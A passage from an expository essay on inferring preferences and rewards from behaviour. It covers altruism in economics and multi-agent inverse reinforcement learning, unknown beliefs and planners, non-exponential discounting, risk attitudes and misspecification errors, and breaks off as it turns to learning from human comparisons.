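Anna's choices revealed her concern for Beth because they affected what Beth got. Most purchases don't noticeably affect anyone else. *Other-Regarding Preferences in General Equilibrium* (Dufwenberg, Heidhues and colleagues, 2009) works out what this means for competitive markets. In the model, each consumer takes prices as given and chooses only their own goods, but their preferences can depend on what everyone else consumes and could afford.

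They say that a consumer behaves *as if classical* if the consumer's demand depends only on prices and their own income. Let $x$ be the consumer's own goods, and let $z$ be everyone else's consumption together with everyone's budgets. Their first theorem says that a consumer behaves as if classical whenever the consumer's utility has the form

$$V(m(x), z),$$

where $V$ increases with $m$. These are separable preferences, and $m$ is the consumer's *internal utility*. Whatever $z$ is, the best bundle is the affordable one with the highest $m$. The theorem also works in the other direction, provided that demand changes smoothly with prices and income: a consumer who behaves as if classical must have preferences of this form. The formula allows more than the term $b(z)$ of the previous section, since other people's circumstances can also change how much the consumer's own goods matter, as long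 as they never change which bundle is best.

Many well-known models of concern for others have this form. In one that goes back to the economist Francis Edgeworth, a person's utility is their own internal utility plus some multiple of the average of everyone else's. The multiple can be positive for a kind person or negative for a spiteful one, but it doesn't affect what they buy. Several popular models of people who dislike inequality are separable too. Somebody who wants a bicycle more when their friends have bicycles does not have separable preferences, and you could tell this from their shopping. But you would learn only that they like cycling with friends, not whether they care if those friends are well off.

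The second theorem extends this to the whole market. If everyone has separable preferences and always wants more goods for themselves, the possible equilibrium prices and purchases are the same as if everyone cared only about their own internal utility. So an observer can learn no more about altruism or envy from prices than from individual purchases.

Each assumption excludes a way that concern for others could affect behaviour. A buyer large enough to move prices might buy less bread to keep it cheap for the neighbours. Somebody who feels bad enough about being better off than their friends might leave part of their income unspent. The model also assumes that firms maximise profit, and Dufwenberg and colleagues point out that small shareholders who envy a large one might vote against maximising it.

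### The same purchases in a kind society and a hateful one

Dufwenberg and colleagues describe a society of two people in which each person's utility is their own internal utility minus twice the other's. If both have an internal utility of 1, each has a total utility of −1, and destroying all the goods would raise both totals to 0. In a second society, each person adds half of the other's internal utility to their own, so each has a total of 1.5 and destroying the goods would hurt them both. People in both societies buy exactly the same things. An economist who assumed that purchases reveal everything people want would predict demand correctly in both societies, but would also recommend economic growth in both, even though the people in the first would prefer to have nothing.

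Purchases don't show what kind of concern people have for others either. A childless voter may want every family to be able to afford child care, whether or not the family uses it. Another may care only about how well families do. Both buy the same things for themselves, but a subsidy that no family takes up would please only the first.

A central result of economics is that a competitive market leaves no way to make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. This result generally fails when people care about each other. To adapt an example from Dufwenberg and colleagues, suppose two rich people have one unit of food each and a poor person has none. Each rich person values a unit of their own food at 1 and a unit for the poor person at 2/3. Neither will give alone, because they would lose 1 and gain 2/3. If both gave, each would lose 1 and gain 4/3, so all three would be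 better off.

This example also shows how an observer could misjudge people even when they are free to give. Both rich people could have helped the poor person, and neither did. Their refusal shows only that each values a unit for the poor person less than a unit for themselves, but an observer could take it as proof of selfishness.

### Changing the price of giving

If a charity doubled every donation, each rich person would gain 4/3 by giving up one unit, so both would give. Varying the price of giving in this way reveals more about how much a person cares.

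Suppose Anna has ten tokens to divide between herself and a stranger. Each token she keeps is worth £1 to her. The table shows how many she gives away, depending on how much each one is worth to the stranger.

| What Anna cares about | Worth 33p | Worth £1 | Worth £3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own money only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Her own money plus half the stranger's | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Equal amounts for both | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
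| The product of the two amounts | 5 | 5 | 5 |

When a token is worth £1 to both Anna and the stranger, her behaviour in the first row matches the second, and her behaviour in the third matches the fourth. When a token is worth £3 to the stranger and still £1 to her, she behaves differently in all four rows. If her utility is her own money plus some multiple of the stranger's, we can work out the multiple from the point at which she starts to give. For example, if she starts to give when a token is worth £2 to the stranger, the multiple is 0.5.

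In an experiment that James Andreoni and John Miller published in 2002 as *Giving According to GARP*, people divided tokens between themselves and an anonymous partner at various exchange rates. More than 98% made choices consistent with maximising some utility function. Over 40% followed one of three simple rules exactly: they kept everything (about a quarter of all participants), made the two payoffs equal, or gave the tokens to whoever would get the most money from them.

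These choices measure how willing people are to give, but not why they give. Simon and colleagues distinguish wanting another person to be better off from enjoying the act of contributing. Someone who only wants the other person to be better off would be just as glad if somebody else made the donation. People may also give because they expect something in return, and Dziewulski and Woźny cite research showing that purely self-interested people can behave generously to sustain long-term cooperation. That explanation is less likely when the partner is anonymous and the giver will never meet them.

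### Changing the partner

An observer can also vary whom the agent's choices affect. Dziewulski and Woźny consider a parent who chooses for both themselves and a child, and whose preferences may depend on what the child wants. The parent's *core preferences* are the ones they follow whenever the child is indifferent. Suppose a father always picks a western when he takes his daughter to the cinema. He may like westerns, or he may be pleasing her. If he also picks a western over a comedy when he takes his son, who likes both equally, the choice reflects his own taste.

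This method provably gives a unique answer if the children's possible preferences vary enough. Specifically, whenever two possible children would rank a pair of options in opposite ways, some other possible child must be indifferent between the two options. The argument uses only rankings, so it avoids the problem of units, but it assumes that the parent knows exactly what each child wants.

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, apply a similar idea to inverse reinforcement learning. Each agent $i$ in a group of $n$ has an *intrinsic reward* $r_i$, which depends on the state and its own action, and an altruism weight $w_i$. It pursues the combined reward

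$$R_i = r_i(s,a_i) + \frac{w_i}{n-1}\sum_{k \ne i} r_k(s,a_k).$$

An agent with a weight of 0 is selfish, one with a weight of 1 cares as much about the others' average reward as about its own, and one with a negative weight wants the others to do badly. The agents are entropy-regularised and respond to one another. They are in a *quantal response equilibrium* when none of them could do better by changing its policy alone.

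### What one group leaves open

In equilibrium, each agent's policy satisfies a version of the formula for a single agent:

$$\lambda \log \pi_i(a|s) = r_i(s,a) + \frac{w_i}{n-1}\sum_{k \ne i} \bar r_k(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T_i(s'|s,a)\,V_i(s') - V_i(s).$$

Here $\bar r_k(s)$ is the average intrinsic reward that agent $k$ gets in state $s$, and $T_i$ gives the transition probabilities that agent $i$ faces, averaged over what the others might do.

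The altruism term doesn't contain the agent's own action $a$. The others' rewards today depend on the state and on their own actions, so the agent can help them only by improving tomorrow's state. Suppose Anna and Beth share a flat, and Anna cleans the kitchen every night. Her cleaning tonight gives Beth a cleaner kitchen tomorrow, but not today.

Because the altruism term depends only on the state, an observer can delete it and add the same amount to Anna's intrinsic reward. This describes a selfish Anna who likes clean kitchens and behaves exactly as the altruistic Anna does. The observer can do the same for Beth, so watching the two of them together, however long, will not show whether either cares about the other.

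Villin and Dimitrakakis also show that even if the altruism weights were known, the intrinsic rewards could still differ by potential shaping, as they can for a single agent.

Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that the equilibrium is unique for given rewards, but some games have several. Suppose two cyclists approach each other on a path. Each earns 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. With $\lambda = 1/3$ there are three equilibria: each cyclist keeps left 93% of the time, each keeps right 93% of the time, or each chooses left or right with equal probability. The formula for the policy holds in all three, so an observer watching the cyclists can still use it to learn about their rewards. But knowing the rewards would not be enough to predict which side they will keep to.

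### What a second group adds

Now suppose Beth moves out and Carl moves in. Carl behaves differently, so Anna faces different transition probabilities, much as if she had moved to a new environment. Carl also has different intrinsic rewards, so any concern she has for her flatmate now has a different effect.

Suppose the observer finds that a clean kitchen is worth 3 to Anna in total when she lives with Beth, and 1 when she lives with Carl. If Carl gets nothing out of a clean kitchen, then 1 is Anna's own enjoyment and the other 2 is her concern for Beth. If a clean kitchen is worth 4 to Beth, Anna's altruism weight is 2/4, or 0.5. To learn Beth's value, the observer has to watch Beth too, but she may clean partly for Anna's sake, so the observer also needs to see her with somebody else.

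The main theorem of Villin and Dimitrakakis generalises this. It applies when there is one more agent than a group needs and every agent is observed in two different groups. These observations identify every altruism weight exactly, and every intrinsic reward up to a constant, if and only if each agent's two sets of transition probabilities satisfy the rank condition that Rolland and colleagues gave for two environments. Three groups can be enough. For example, if three flatmates live two at a time, each person appears in two of the three possible pairs.

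The theorem needs at least one exception. Suppose everyone's altruism weight is exactly −1, so each agent cares only about how far it is ahead of the others' average. Adding the same function of the state to every agent's intrinsic reward then leaves everyone's combined reward unchanged, so the addition can't be detected however many groups are observed. If all three flatmates were like this, they would behave the same way whether they all loved clean kitchens equally or all hated them equally. The proof, in the 2025 version of the paper, misses this case. Villin and Dimitrakakis argue that the other agents' rewards would have to offset any such shift in one agent's reward. They then assume that the others' rewards can shift only by a constant, which is part of what they need to prove.

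Changing partners doesn't help with exogenous variables either. If none of the flatmates can affect the weather, the rank condition fails, and the observer cannot learn how much any of them likes sunshine.

### Tests on simulated agents

The rank condition is hard to check when the data are limited, and an observer usually can't choose who works with whom. Villin and Dimitrakakis therefore developed two Bayesian methods that use whatever groups are available. The direct method assumes that the agents are in equilibrium and searches for rewards that make the observed actions likely, calculating a new equilibrium for every candidate reward. The other method first estimates the agents' policies from the data. It then gives more weight to rewards under which each policy is close to the best noisy response to the others, which avoids calculating equilibria.

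They tested both methods on randomly generated games with three players, 512 states and five actions. The players were drawn from four agents, which makes four possible groups of three. Each method received a total of 200 runs of 1,000 steps, either all from one group or divided among the four groups. The table shows the error in the estimated altruism weights, on a scale where guessing at random would score 1.

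| Method | Several groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
| Policies first | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Direct | 0.040 | 0.059 |

For the method that estimates policies first, using data from several groups reduced the error by more than 90%, even though it had less data on each group. The direct method did surprisingly well with a single group, where in theory behaviour alone cannot separate altruism from intrinsic reward. It helped that the simulated agents were in the kind of equilibrium this method assumes. Both methods also restricted intrinsic rewards to between 0 and 1, and the true ones were all exactly 0 or 1. Explaining Anna's altruism as her own love of clean kitchens would often require a reward outside that range, so the limits may have ruled out many alternative explanations.

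The direct method was less reliable in games with four players, and it took about 16 times as long as the other method when both used several groups. Two existing methods, which used only one group, had errors of 0.855 and 3.313, and the second did much worse than guessing.

The results also depended on the prior. In further tests in the 2025 version, both methods struggled when the prior on rewards was very narrow or very wide. With a nearly uniform prior, their estimates of the intrinsic rewards were no better than random guesses. Observing an agent in several groups can show how much it cares about others if the data is unlimited, but with 200 runs the prior still had a lot of influence.

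### An assistant in the kitchen

Knowing what somebody wants matters most when you are trying to help them. Villin and Dimitrakakis tested this in a simulated kitchen based on the video game *Overcooked*, where two of three chefs at a time make and deliver soup. One chef earned a reward for delivering, another for cooking, and the third for both. All three were selfish or slightly hostile, with altruism weights between −0.25 and 0, and could get in each other's way, for example by blocking the cooking pot.

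The researchers gave the learning methods 1,000 runs, either of one pair of chefs or of all three pairs. They then replaced one chef with an AI partner that used the inferred rewards, and set its altruism weight to values from −8 to 8. The remaining chef pursued its own true reward. The researchers compared this chef's performance with what it would have been if the AI partner had used the true rewards.

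With data from all three pairs, the method that starts by estimating policies produced partners almost as helpful or harmful as intended, although the data included no helpful chef. The error in the remaining chef's return was 0.025, compared with 0.330 when the method had data from only one pair.

An existing method, multi-agent marginal Q-learning, was also given only one pair, and its error was 0.450. It estimated the chefs' altruism about as well as the new method did with one pair, but its estimate of their intrinsic rewards was worse. Making its AI partner more altruistic did not help the other chef, and in some cases made that chef worse off. If the partner's estimate of a chef's rewards is wrong, a higher altruism weight makes it pursue the wrong goal more strongly.

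### What the model assumes about the agents

All of these agents were simulated and fitted the model exactly. The kitchen had 3,420 states, and the researchers used only environments small enough to handle without approximations such as neural networks. The method would also require real flatmates to satisfy some strong assumptions.

Agents in the model know each other's intrinsic rewards. If Anna didn't realise that Carl never notices the mess, she would go on cleaning for his sake, and the observer would conclude that she likes a clean kitchen herself. Villin and Dimitrakakis consider the assumption reasonable for people who know each other well, and note that without it the agents' behaviour would change as they learned about one another.

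The observer's reasoning about Anna also depends on the assumption that an agent's altruism weight is the same for every partner. Suppose instead that a clean kitchen is worth nothing to her and 4 to each of her flatmates, and that she gives Beth a weight of 0.75 and Carl a weight of 0.25. Her totals are again 3 with Beth and 1 with Carl. To separate her own taste from her affection for Carl, the observer would need to see her make choices that affect nobody else, for example while living alone.

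Finally, the model gives all agents the same $\lambda$, which provides a common unit for comparing their rewards. If Beth's $\lambda$ is twice Anna's, her choices are noisier, and an observer who assumes the two values are equal will think everything matters half as much to Beth as it does. Anna's sacrifices for her will then look twice as generous as they are.

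## What if the agent's beliefs or way of choosing are also unknown?

So far, the observer has usually known what the agent believed about its environment and how it turned its preferences into choices. An observer of a real person often knows neither, and has to infer both, along with the person's preferences, from the same choices.

### Probabilities and stakes

Dan and Ella each decide in the morning whether to take a raincoat to work. The usual assumption in economics is that they pick the option $x$ with the highest expected utility,

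$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(s,x),$$

where $p(s)$ is the probability they give to the state $s$ (rain or dry weather) and $u(s,x)$ is the utility of the option in that state. Only the product of the two matters, so a lower probability can offset a higher utility.

| | Believed chance of rain | Rain, no coat | Rain, coat | Dry, no coat | Dry, coat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | 50% | 0 | 4 | 12 | 9 |
| Ella | 25% | 0 | 8 | 8 | 6 |

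For both Dan and Ella, leaving the coat at home has an expected utility of 6 and taking it has an expected utility of 6.5. Dan thinks rain is quite likely, while Ella thinks it is unlikely but has more to gain from a coat if it rains. More generally, an observer can replace the probabilities $p(s)$ with any others $q(s)$, as long as both give every state some chance, and keep every option's expected utility the same by multiplying the utilities in each state by $p(s)/q(s)$. The observer can also add a separate constant to the utilities for each kind of weather without changing which option is best, as with anything the agent cannot control.

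Dan and Ella stop making the same choice when their beliefs change. Suppose they both trust a forecast that gives a 30% chance of rain. Taking a coat raises Dan's utility by 4 if it rains and lowers it by 3 if it doesn't, so he leaves his coat at home. Taking a coat raises Ella's utility by 8 if it rains and lowers it by only 2 if it doesn't, so she takes hers.

Standard theories of subjective probability, such as Leonard Savage's from 1954, avoid this problem by assuming that a prize is worth the same in every state. Someone indifferent between winning £10 if it rains and winning £10 if it stays dry must then think rain and dry weather equally likely. But £10 may be worth more to them in the rain, when they could spend it on a taxi.

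In *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990), Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane used an example with two currencies to show that choices cannot reveal which prizes keep their value whatever happens. Suppose a dollar will buy 100 yen if one candidate wins an election and 150 yen if her rival does. Suppose also that a trader values money in proportion to its amount and is indifferent between getting a dollar if she wins and getting a dollar if he wins. If dollars are worth the same to the trader either way, the trader thinks each candidate has a 50% chance. At these exchange rates, though, the trader must also be indifferent between 100 yen if she wins and 150 yen if he does. If yen are worth the same either way, the trader gives her a 60% chance. Both accounts fit every bet the trader would accept.

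In 1983, Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed gathering additional evidence by asking people what they would choose if the states had specified probabilities. The observer assumes that people's utilities are the same in these hypothetical cases as in real ones. Dan would start taking a coat when the stated chance of rain passed 43%, and Ella when it passed 20%. These answers show how much is at stake for them in each kind of weather, so the observer can then infer their beliefs from their ordinary choices. The method depends on people knowing what they would do if they held different beliefs.

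### Beliefs about what actions will do

In a Markov decision process, the agent also has beliefs about the transition probabilities. For the cat that moves between two rooms, the rewards are four numbers and the beliefs are another four, the probabilities it assigns to ending up in room B after each action in each room. The discount factor is a ninth unknown, but the cat's behaviour still supplies only two numbers.

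Economists usually assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities, which the analyst can estimate from data. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption and point out that algorithms also rely on it when they learn directly from recorded transitions without estimating probabilities. After fixing the beliefs and the discount factor, the analyst can use an anchor action to identify the rewards as before.

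Known rewards can likewise help identify beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis by Anderson, Rosen, Rust and Wong, who assumed that a server earns 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. Under that assumption, the direction of the serves is evidence of how the server thinks direction affects the chance of winning.

Even so, the choices determine only differences between beliefs. Suppose one point will decide a match, and a server with $\lambda = 0.1$ serves wide 73% of the time. This server must think serving wide raises the chance of winning by about ten percentage points, but the increase could be from 50% to 60% or from 70% to 80%. The researchers therefore also had to restrict the form of the beliefs. They concluded that distorted beliefs explain why the players fall short of the best strategy.

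If we know only some of the rewards, we need stronger assumptions about the agent's beliefs. Suppose we know the cat's discount factor and all but one of its rewards, and assume it thinks its actions succeed equally often in both rooms. The two unknowns are the missing reward and the believed chance of success, and the cat's behaviour gives us two equations. These may determine both unknowns, but two equations in two unknowns don't always have a single solution.

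The tennis study could identify beliefs as the problem because it assumed that players want to win and choose sensibly given what they believe. Rawat and Rust note that relatively little work tries to distinguish false beliefs from an inability to optimise. Some researchers model people as acting on beliefs that may be false. Others assume that attention has a cost, and infer that cost together with the rewards. All of these approaches have to specify how people choose actions based on what they want.

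### A planner and a reward

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could learn without specifying the agent's beliefs or way of choosing. They describe a person by a reward and a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. The observer knows the person's policy perfectly and looks for a planner and a reward that together produce it.

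Suppose a worker spends everything they earn and saves nothing for old age. The table gives four explanations.

| How the worker chooses | What the worker wants |
|---|---|
| Gives too little weight to the future | A pleasant life now and a comfortable old age |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | To spend money, for its own sake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | To save money, for its own sake |
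| Spends everything, regardless of what they want | Nothing |

Most people would favour the short-sighted worker as the explanation. But the worker who loves spending is perfectly rational, since every action they take earns a reward of 1 and any other would earn 0. The worker who loves saving is perfectly anti-rational, which means they always choose the worst action according to their own preferences.

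Any explanation can be turned into its opposite by reversing the sign of the reward and adding a step to the planner that reverses it back before making any decisions. The behaviour stays the same, so the short-sighted worker has a counterpart who wants an unpleasant life and a poor old age, and is bad at getting them. Every possible reward fits the worker's behaviour, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always spends.

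Watching the worker in extra environments doesn't help, because the two reversals cancel out in every environment.

This ambiguity limits how safely anyone can help the worker. Suppose that under some reward the best plan earns 10 and the worst earns 0, and the helper follows a plan that earns 7, a loss of 3 compared with the best plan. If the true reward is the opposite one, the best plan earns 0 and the helper's earns −7, a loss of 7. The two losses add up to 10 whichever plan the helper follows, so one of them is always at least 5. Building on a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that the helper can never rule out a loss of at least half the largest possible one.

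### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists often choose the simplest explanation that fits their data, and one might hope that doing so here would rule out the stranger workers. Mindermann and Armstrong measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out, called its *Kolmogorov complexity*.

A program that contains a planner and a reward can produce the policy with one more short instruction, which applies the planner to the reward. So no explanation can be much simpler than the policy. The strange explanations come close to this limit. A program that already contains the worker's policy needs only a line or two more to produce the explanation that the worker loves spending. It gives a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and tells the planner to pick the highest reward. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward adds very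 little to a program, so any explanation and its opposite are about equally simple.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, so someone could design a language that expresses the short-sighted worker in a single character. Mindermann and Armstrong exclude such languages by considering only those in which short programs can perform basic operations, like reversing a sign.

They also argue that the explanation people would accept is more complex than the strange ones. It would have to include the strength of each bias in each situation. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The explanation would also have to include answers to disputed questions about what is rational. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the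 Allais paradox, a puzzle involving gambles, participants gave different answers, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers.

Mindermann and Armstrong offer this last part as a conjecture, because nobody has precisely defined an acceptable explanation. If the conjecture is false, simplicity might favour the short-sighted worker over the lover of spending. It still wouldn't favour the short-sighted worker over the worker's opposite, who is always about as simple.

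### Assumptions about people

Mindermann and Armstrong call the missing assumptions about the reward or the planner *normative assumptions*. Observation alone cannot establish them. Mindermann and Armstrong point out that people judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Since the argument applies to human observers too, people must already share some of these assumptions.

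The weak assumption that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want rules out the worker who loves saving, but not the worker who loves spending, who gets exactly what they want. To exclude the second worker, the observer has to know something about human wishes, such as that people usually want money for what it buys.

Psychology can supply assumptions about planners. Some researchers build a known bias, such as procrastination, into the model and infer its strength together with the person's preferences. A more ambitious idea is that many biases result from making the best use of limited time and brainpower. If so, a theory of those limits could predict the planner. Mindermann and Armstrong think this would be extremely difficult in practice, and object that the idea treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

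Another reply is to use evidence other than behaviour. The impossibility result covers observers who know only what a person does. Two planners with the same behaviour can work differently inside, so a brain scan might distinguish a worker who thinks about old age from one who spends by reflex. The observer would still have to decide which quantity in the brain counts as the reward.

Asking the worker is easier, but if they say they regret not saving, that supports the short-sighted explanation only if we assume that people are mostly right and honest about their regrets. Speaking is behaviour too, and without that assumption, a planner could produce those words whatever the worker wanted. Mindermann and Armstrong cite research showing that people overlook their own biases and that the order of the questions can change how they describe their values.

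### Learning biases from known rewards

An observer could instead learn a person's planner from tasks where the reward is known, then use it to infer the reward in other tasks. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 with simulated agents moving around small grids. Some of the agents were short-sighted, and others overestimated or underestimated the chance that their moves would succeed.

The researchers used a neural network as the planner. In one version, they trained it on tasks with known rewards, then kept it fixed and searched for the rewards that best explained the agent's behaviour in new tasks. In another version, where they knew none of the rewards, they started the network as a nearly optimal planner and let it adapt to the agent. This amounts to assuming that the agent is not too far from rational.

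Learning the planner gave better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias. But a neural network only approximates planning, and replacing an exact planner with one lost more accuracy than learning the bias gained. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for now, learners should combine data with what psychologists know about human biases. Skalse and Abate cite the experiment as evidence that the approach faces significant practical challenges.

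Better networks would help, but the method also assumes that people plan the same way in both sets of tasks, and someone who plans carefully at chess may plan carelessly for their pension. The observer must also be right about the known rewards. For example, an observer who assumes that chess players want to win may misread a parent who is trying to lose to a small child.

### Plans that people abandon

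Psychologists have documented some departures from the standard model well enough to put them into equations. Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes *exponential* discounting, in which each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by the same proportion. Much research suggests that people and other animals are closer to *hyperbolic* discounting, in which a reward $t$ steps away counts for $1/(1+kt)$ of its full value, so early steps of delay reduce its value by a larger proportion than later ones.

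*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates this with a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising has −16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards has 30. Going home at any point earns nothing. With $k = 1$, the whole plan is worth $-1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1$ at the start, so it beats going home. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, so they would rather go home. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never leads to this kind of reversal.

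It is therefore no longer obvious what an optimal agent would do. A *resolute* agent sticks to its original plan and exercises. A *naive* agent buys the membership, expecting to use it, and then goes home. A *sophisticated* agent foresees that it won't exercise and doesn't buy the membership. With exponential discounting, all three behave the same way.

An observer who assumes exponential discounting will misread the naive agent. Paying for a membership and going home is worse than just going home, whatever the discount factor. The observer would have to conclude that the agent enjoys buying memberships or values going home from a gym.

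Knowing exactly how the agent discounts solves this problem, but the reward is still not fully determined. Skalse and Abate study noisy versions of these agents in tasks that always end within a limited number of steps. For naive and sophisticated agents, they prove that behaviour determines the reward up to a modified form of potential shaping. This modified shaping has no simple formula, but the observer can calculate it by working backwards from the end of the task. They have no such characterisation for resolute agents, whose choices in a given state can depend on the time.

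The remaining ambiguity matters if somebody wants to use the reward with a different kind of discounting. Here is a second reward that leads to the same behaviour at the gym:

| | Original reward | Alternative reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go home without a membership | 0 | 0 |
| Buy a membership | −1 | 14 |
| Exercise | −16 | −46 |
| Go home after buying | 0 | −30 |
| Enjoy the benefits | 30 | 30 |

Under both rewards, a hyperbolic discounter values the whole plan at 1 at the start and buying a membership without using it at −1. After the purchase, exercising is worth 1 less than going home. Each agent would therefore behave the same under either reward. Now suppose a coach wants to advise the person on what they would do if they discounted consistently, with a factor of 0.9. The whole plan is then worth 8.9 under the original reward, so the coach should recommend the gym, but −3.1 under the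 alternative, so the coach should advise against it.

Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly every task of this kind, for every reward there is another that fits the agent's behaviour equally well but leads to different optimal policies under exponential discounting. The exception is when the exponential discount factor equals the weight the agent puts on the next step relative to the present. So even if we knew exactly how a person's preferences shift over time, we might not be able to infer from their behaviour what they would choose if they were consistent.

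### Attitudes to risk

The standard models also assume that agents care only about the average return. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, by Filippo Lazzati and Alberto Maria Metelli, gives an example in which a person can take €50 for certain or a gamble that pays €150 or nothing. The person may well gamble if they have already won €1,000, but may prefer the safe €50 if they have won nothing. Their choice depends on how much they have earned so far, which a policy based only on the current state cannot express.

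Lazzati and Metelli therefore model an agent that maximises the expected value of $U(G)$, where $G$ is its total reward and $U$ is an increasing function representing its attitude to risk. The agent cares only about the average total reward if $U$ is a straight line, and is averse to risk if the curve flattens as $G$ rises. In an environment without chance events, $U$ doesn't affect which plan the agent chooses, because the plan with the largest total reward is best for any increasing $U$.

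Fifteen members of the researchers' own lab said what they would do in a small five-step game, depending on how much money they had won. Ten gave answers that changed with their winnings. The sample is small and the questions were hypothetical, but the result is some evidence that the standard models leave out something people care about.

Lazzati and Metelli then assume that the observer knows the reward and wants to find $U$. One environment is generally not enough to identify it. Suppose $U(0) = 0$ and somebody who has won nothing prefers €50 to a 50% chance of €150. Then $U(50)$ must be at least half of $U(150)$, but it could be just over half of $U(150)$ or nearly equal to $U(150)$.

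This ambiguity can cause even an observer who only wants to imitate the agent to fail. Lazzati and Metelli show that a policy can be almost perfect under one function $U$ that fits the behaviour and still perform badly under another that fits just as well. If the observer could see every optimal policy for every possible set of rewards and transition probabilities, only one $U$ would fit. No one could observe that much, but the result shows that the ambiguity comes from the limited range of gambles the agent has faced.

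It is harder to infer the reward and the attitude to risk together, a problem Lazzati and Metelli leave for future work. When the agent makes a single choice, the two can be impossible to separate. Suppose one person gets a reward of 100 from a holiday and has $U(G) = \sqrt{G}$, while another gets a reward of 10 and has $U(G) = G$. The holiday has a utility of 10 for both. If every other option also has the same utility for both, they will accept the same gambles.

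An observer can tell the two people apart from a sequence of choices, because two holidays are worth $\sqrt{200}$, or about 14, to the first person and 20 to the second. This assumes that rewards add up over time, so that a second holiday brings as much reward as the first. An observer who thought people got bored with holidays could explain the same choices without any aversion to risk.

### Errors that do little harm

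Every behavioural model is wrong to some extent, so it matters which errors affect the inferred reward. In their broader study of inverse reinforcement learning, Skalse and Abate consider an observer who assumes one behavioural model while the agent follows another. The observer finds a reward that fits the behaviour under the assumed model. Skalse and Abate ask whether this reward must give the same optimal policies as the true one, or the same ranking of all policies.

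For both kinds of noisy agent, the observer can be wrong about how noisy the agent is and still rank policies correctly, because using the wrong $\lambda$ only changes the scale of the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate prove that this is the only error that never changes the ranking.

If the observer only wants to know the optimal policy, the Boltzmann-rational model, in which the agent ignores its own future mistakes, still works when the agent departs much further from it. The agent's mistakes can follow any pattern, as long as it takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. A commuter who is careless on wet mornings and careful on dry ones would meet this condition, even though no single $\lambda$ describes them. The observer would still find the optimal policy, but could get the ranking of the other policies wrong.

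Skalse and Abate find that a model that assumes the agent is optimal is guaranteed to give the right optimal policies only if the agent really is optimal.

### Small errors that do great harm

The noisy models lose their guarantees if the observer is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or the transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate measure the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0, where the rewards rank all policies the same way, to 1, where they rank them in opposite ways. With such an error, the difference between the inferred and true rewards is not guaranteed to be less than 0.5, which Skalse and Abate describe as very large.

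This can happen with the cat, which heads for room B 80% of the time with $\lambda = 1$. Its discount factor is 0.9, but the observer thinks it is 0.89. One reward that fits the cat's choices under the observer's assumption makes room A worth 200 more than room B, but also gives the cat a large immediate reward for heading for B, which slightly outweighs the discounted value of being in A. With the true discount factor, being in A is worth $0.01 \times 200 = 2$ more than the observer thought. That increase exceeds B's earlier advantage of 1.39, so an assistant using this reward with the true discount factor would carry the cat to A.

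Potential shaping is harmless only when its discount factor matches the one in use. Because the shaping can be arbitrarily large, even a tiny mismatch can cause a serious error.

Errors about transitions cause similar problems. Suppose one wet ride in four leaves the commuter's chain rusty, but the observer thinks it is one in five. The observer can then add a penalty of 400 to wet rides that end in rust and a bonus of 100 to those that don't, since by the observer's figures these cancel out on average. They actually lower the average reward of a wet ride by 25. A smaller error in the probability would lower it by the same amount if the penalty and bonus were larger.

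An observer who assumes rational expectations makes this kind of mistake whenever the agent's beliefs are inaccurate. If the commuter misjudges the risk of rust, the observer explains the commuter's choices using transition probabilities the commuter doesn't believe, even if those probabilities accurately describe how the chain rusts.

These results describe what could go wrong if the learner might choose any reward that fits, but a particular learner may do better. For example, the reward that makes both rooms equally valuable to the cat is the same for every discount factor, so a learner that always chose it would not have made the mistake about room A.

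Small errors in the observed policy, such as those from seeing only a limited number of choices, can matter too. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and cycling is worth 0.001 more than the bus to a commuter, who therefore cycles on 50.025% of mornings. If the bus were worth 0.001 more instead, they would cycle on 49.975%, so a tiny error in the estimated frequency can reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate show that any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward has this problem. They add that it may arise only when all the rewards are very close to zero, which they consider unlikely. If the observer could rule out such rewards, errors in the policy would matter less than a wrong discount factor.

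Joey Hong and colleagues (2023) also found that small, carefully constructed biases can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. They were more optimistic about ordinary cases, and gave conditions under which the error in the reward grows only in proportion to the error in the behavioural model. Skalse and Abate reply that one of these conditions, that a single reward fits the data best, is rarely met. Lawrence Chan and colleagues (2021) tested a range of behavioural models from psychology and found that using the wrong model often led to large errors in the reward, but that more accurate models reduced them.

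## Does the problem remain when people compare outcomes instead of demonstrating?

People can often say which of two results they prefer even when they could produce neither. A learner can ask them to compare results instead of watching what they do. Developers of language models rely on this method, called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Comparisons can reveal some things that demonstrations cannot, but each comparison gives information only about the differences between its two options.

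### Fitting a reward to comparisons

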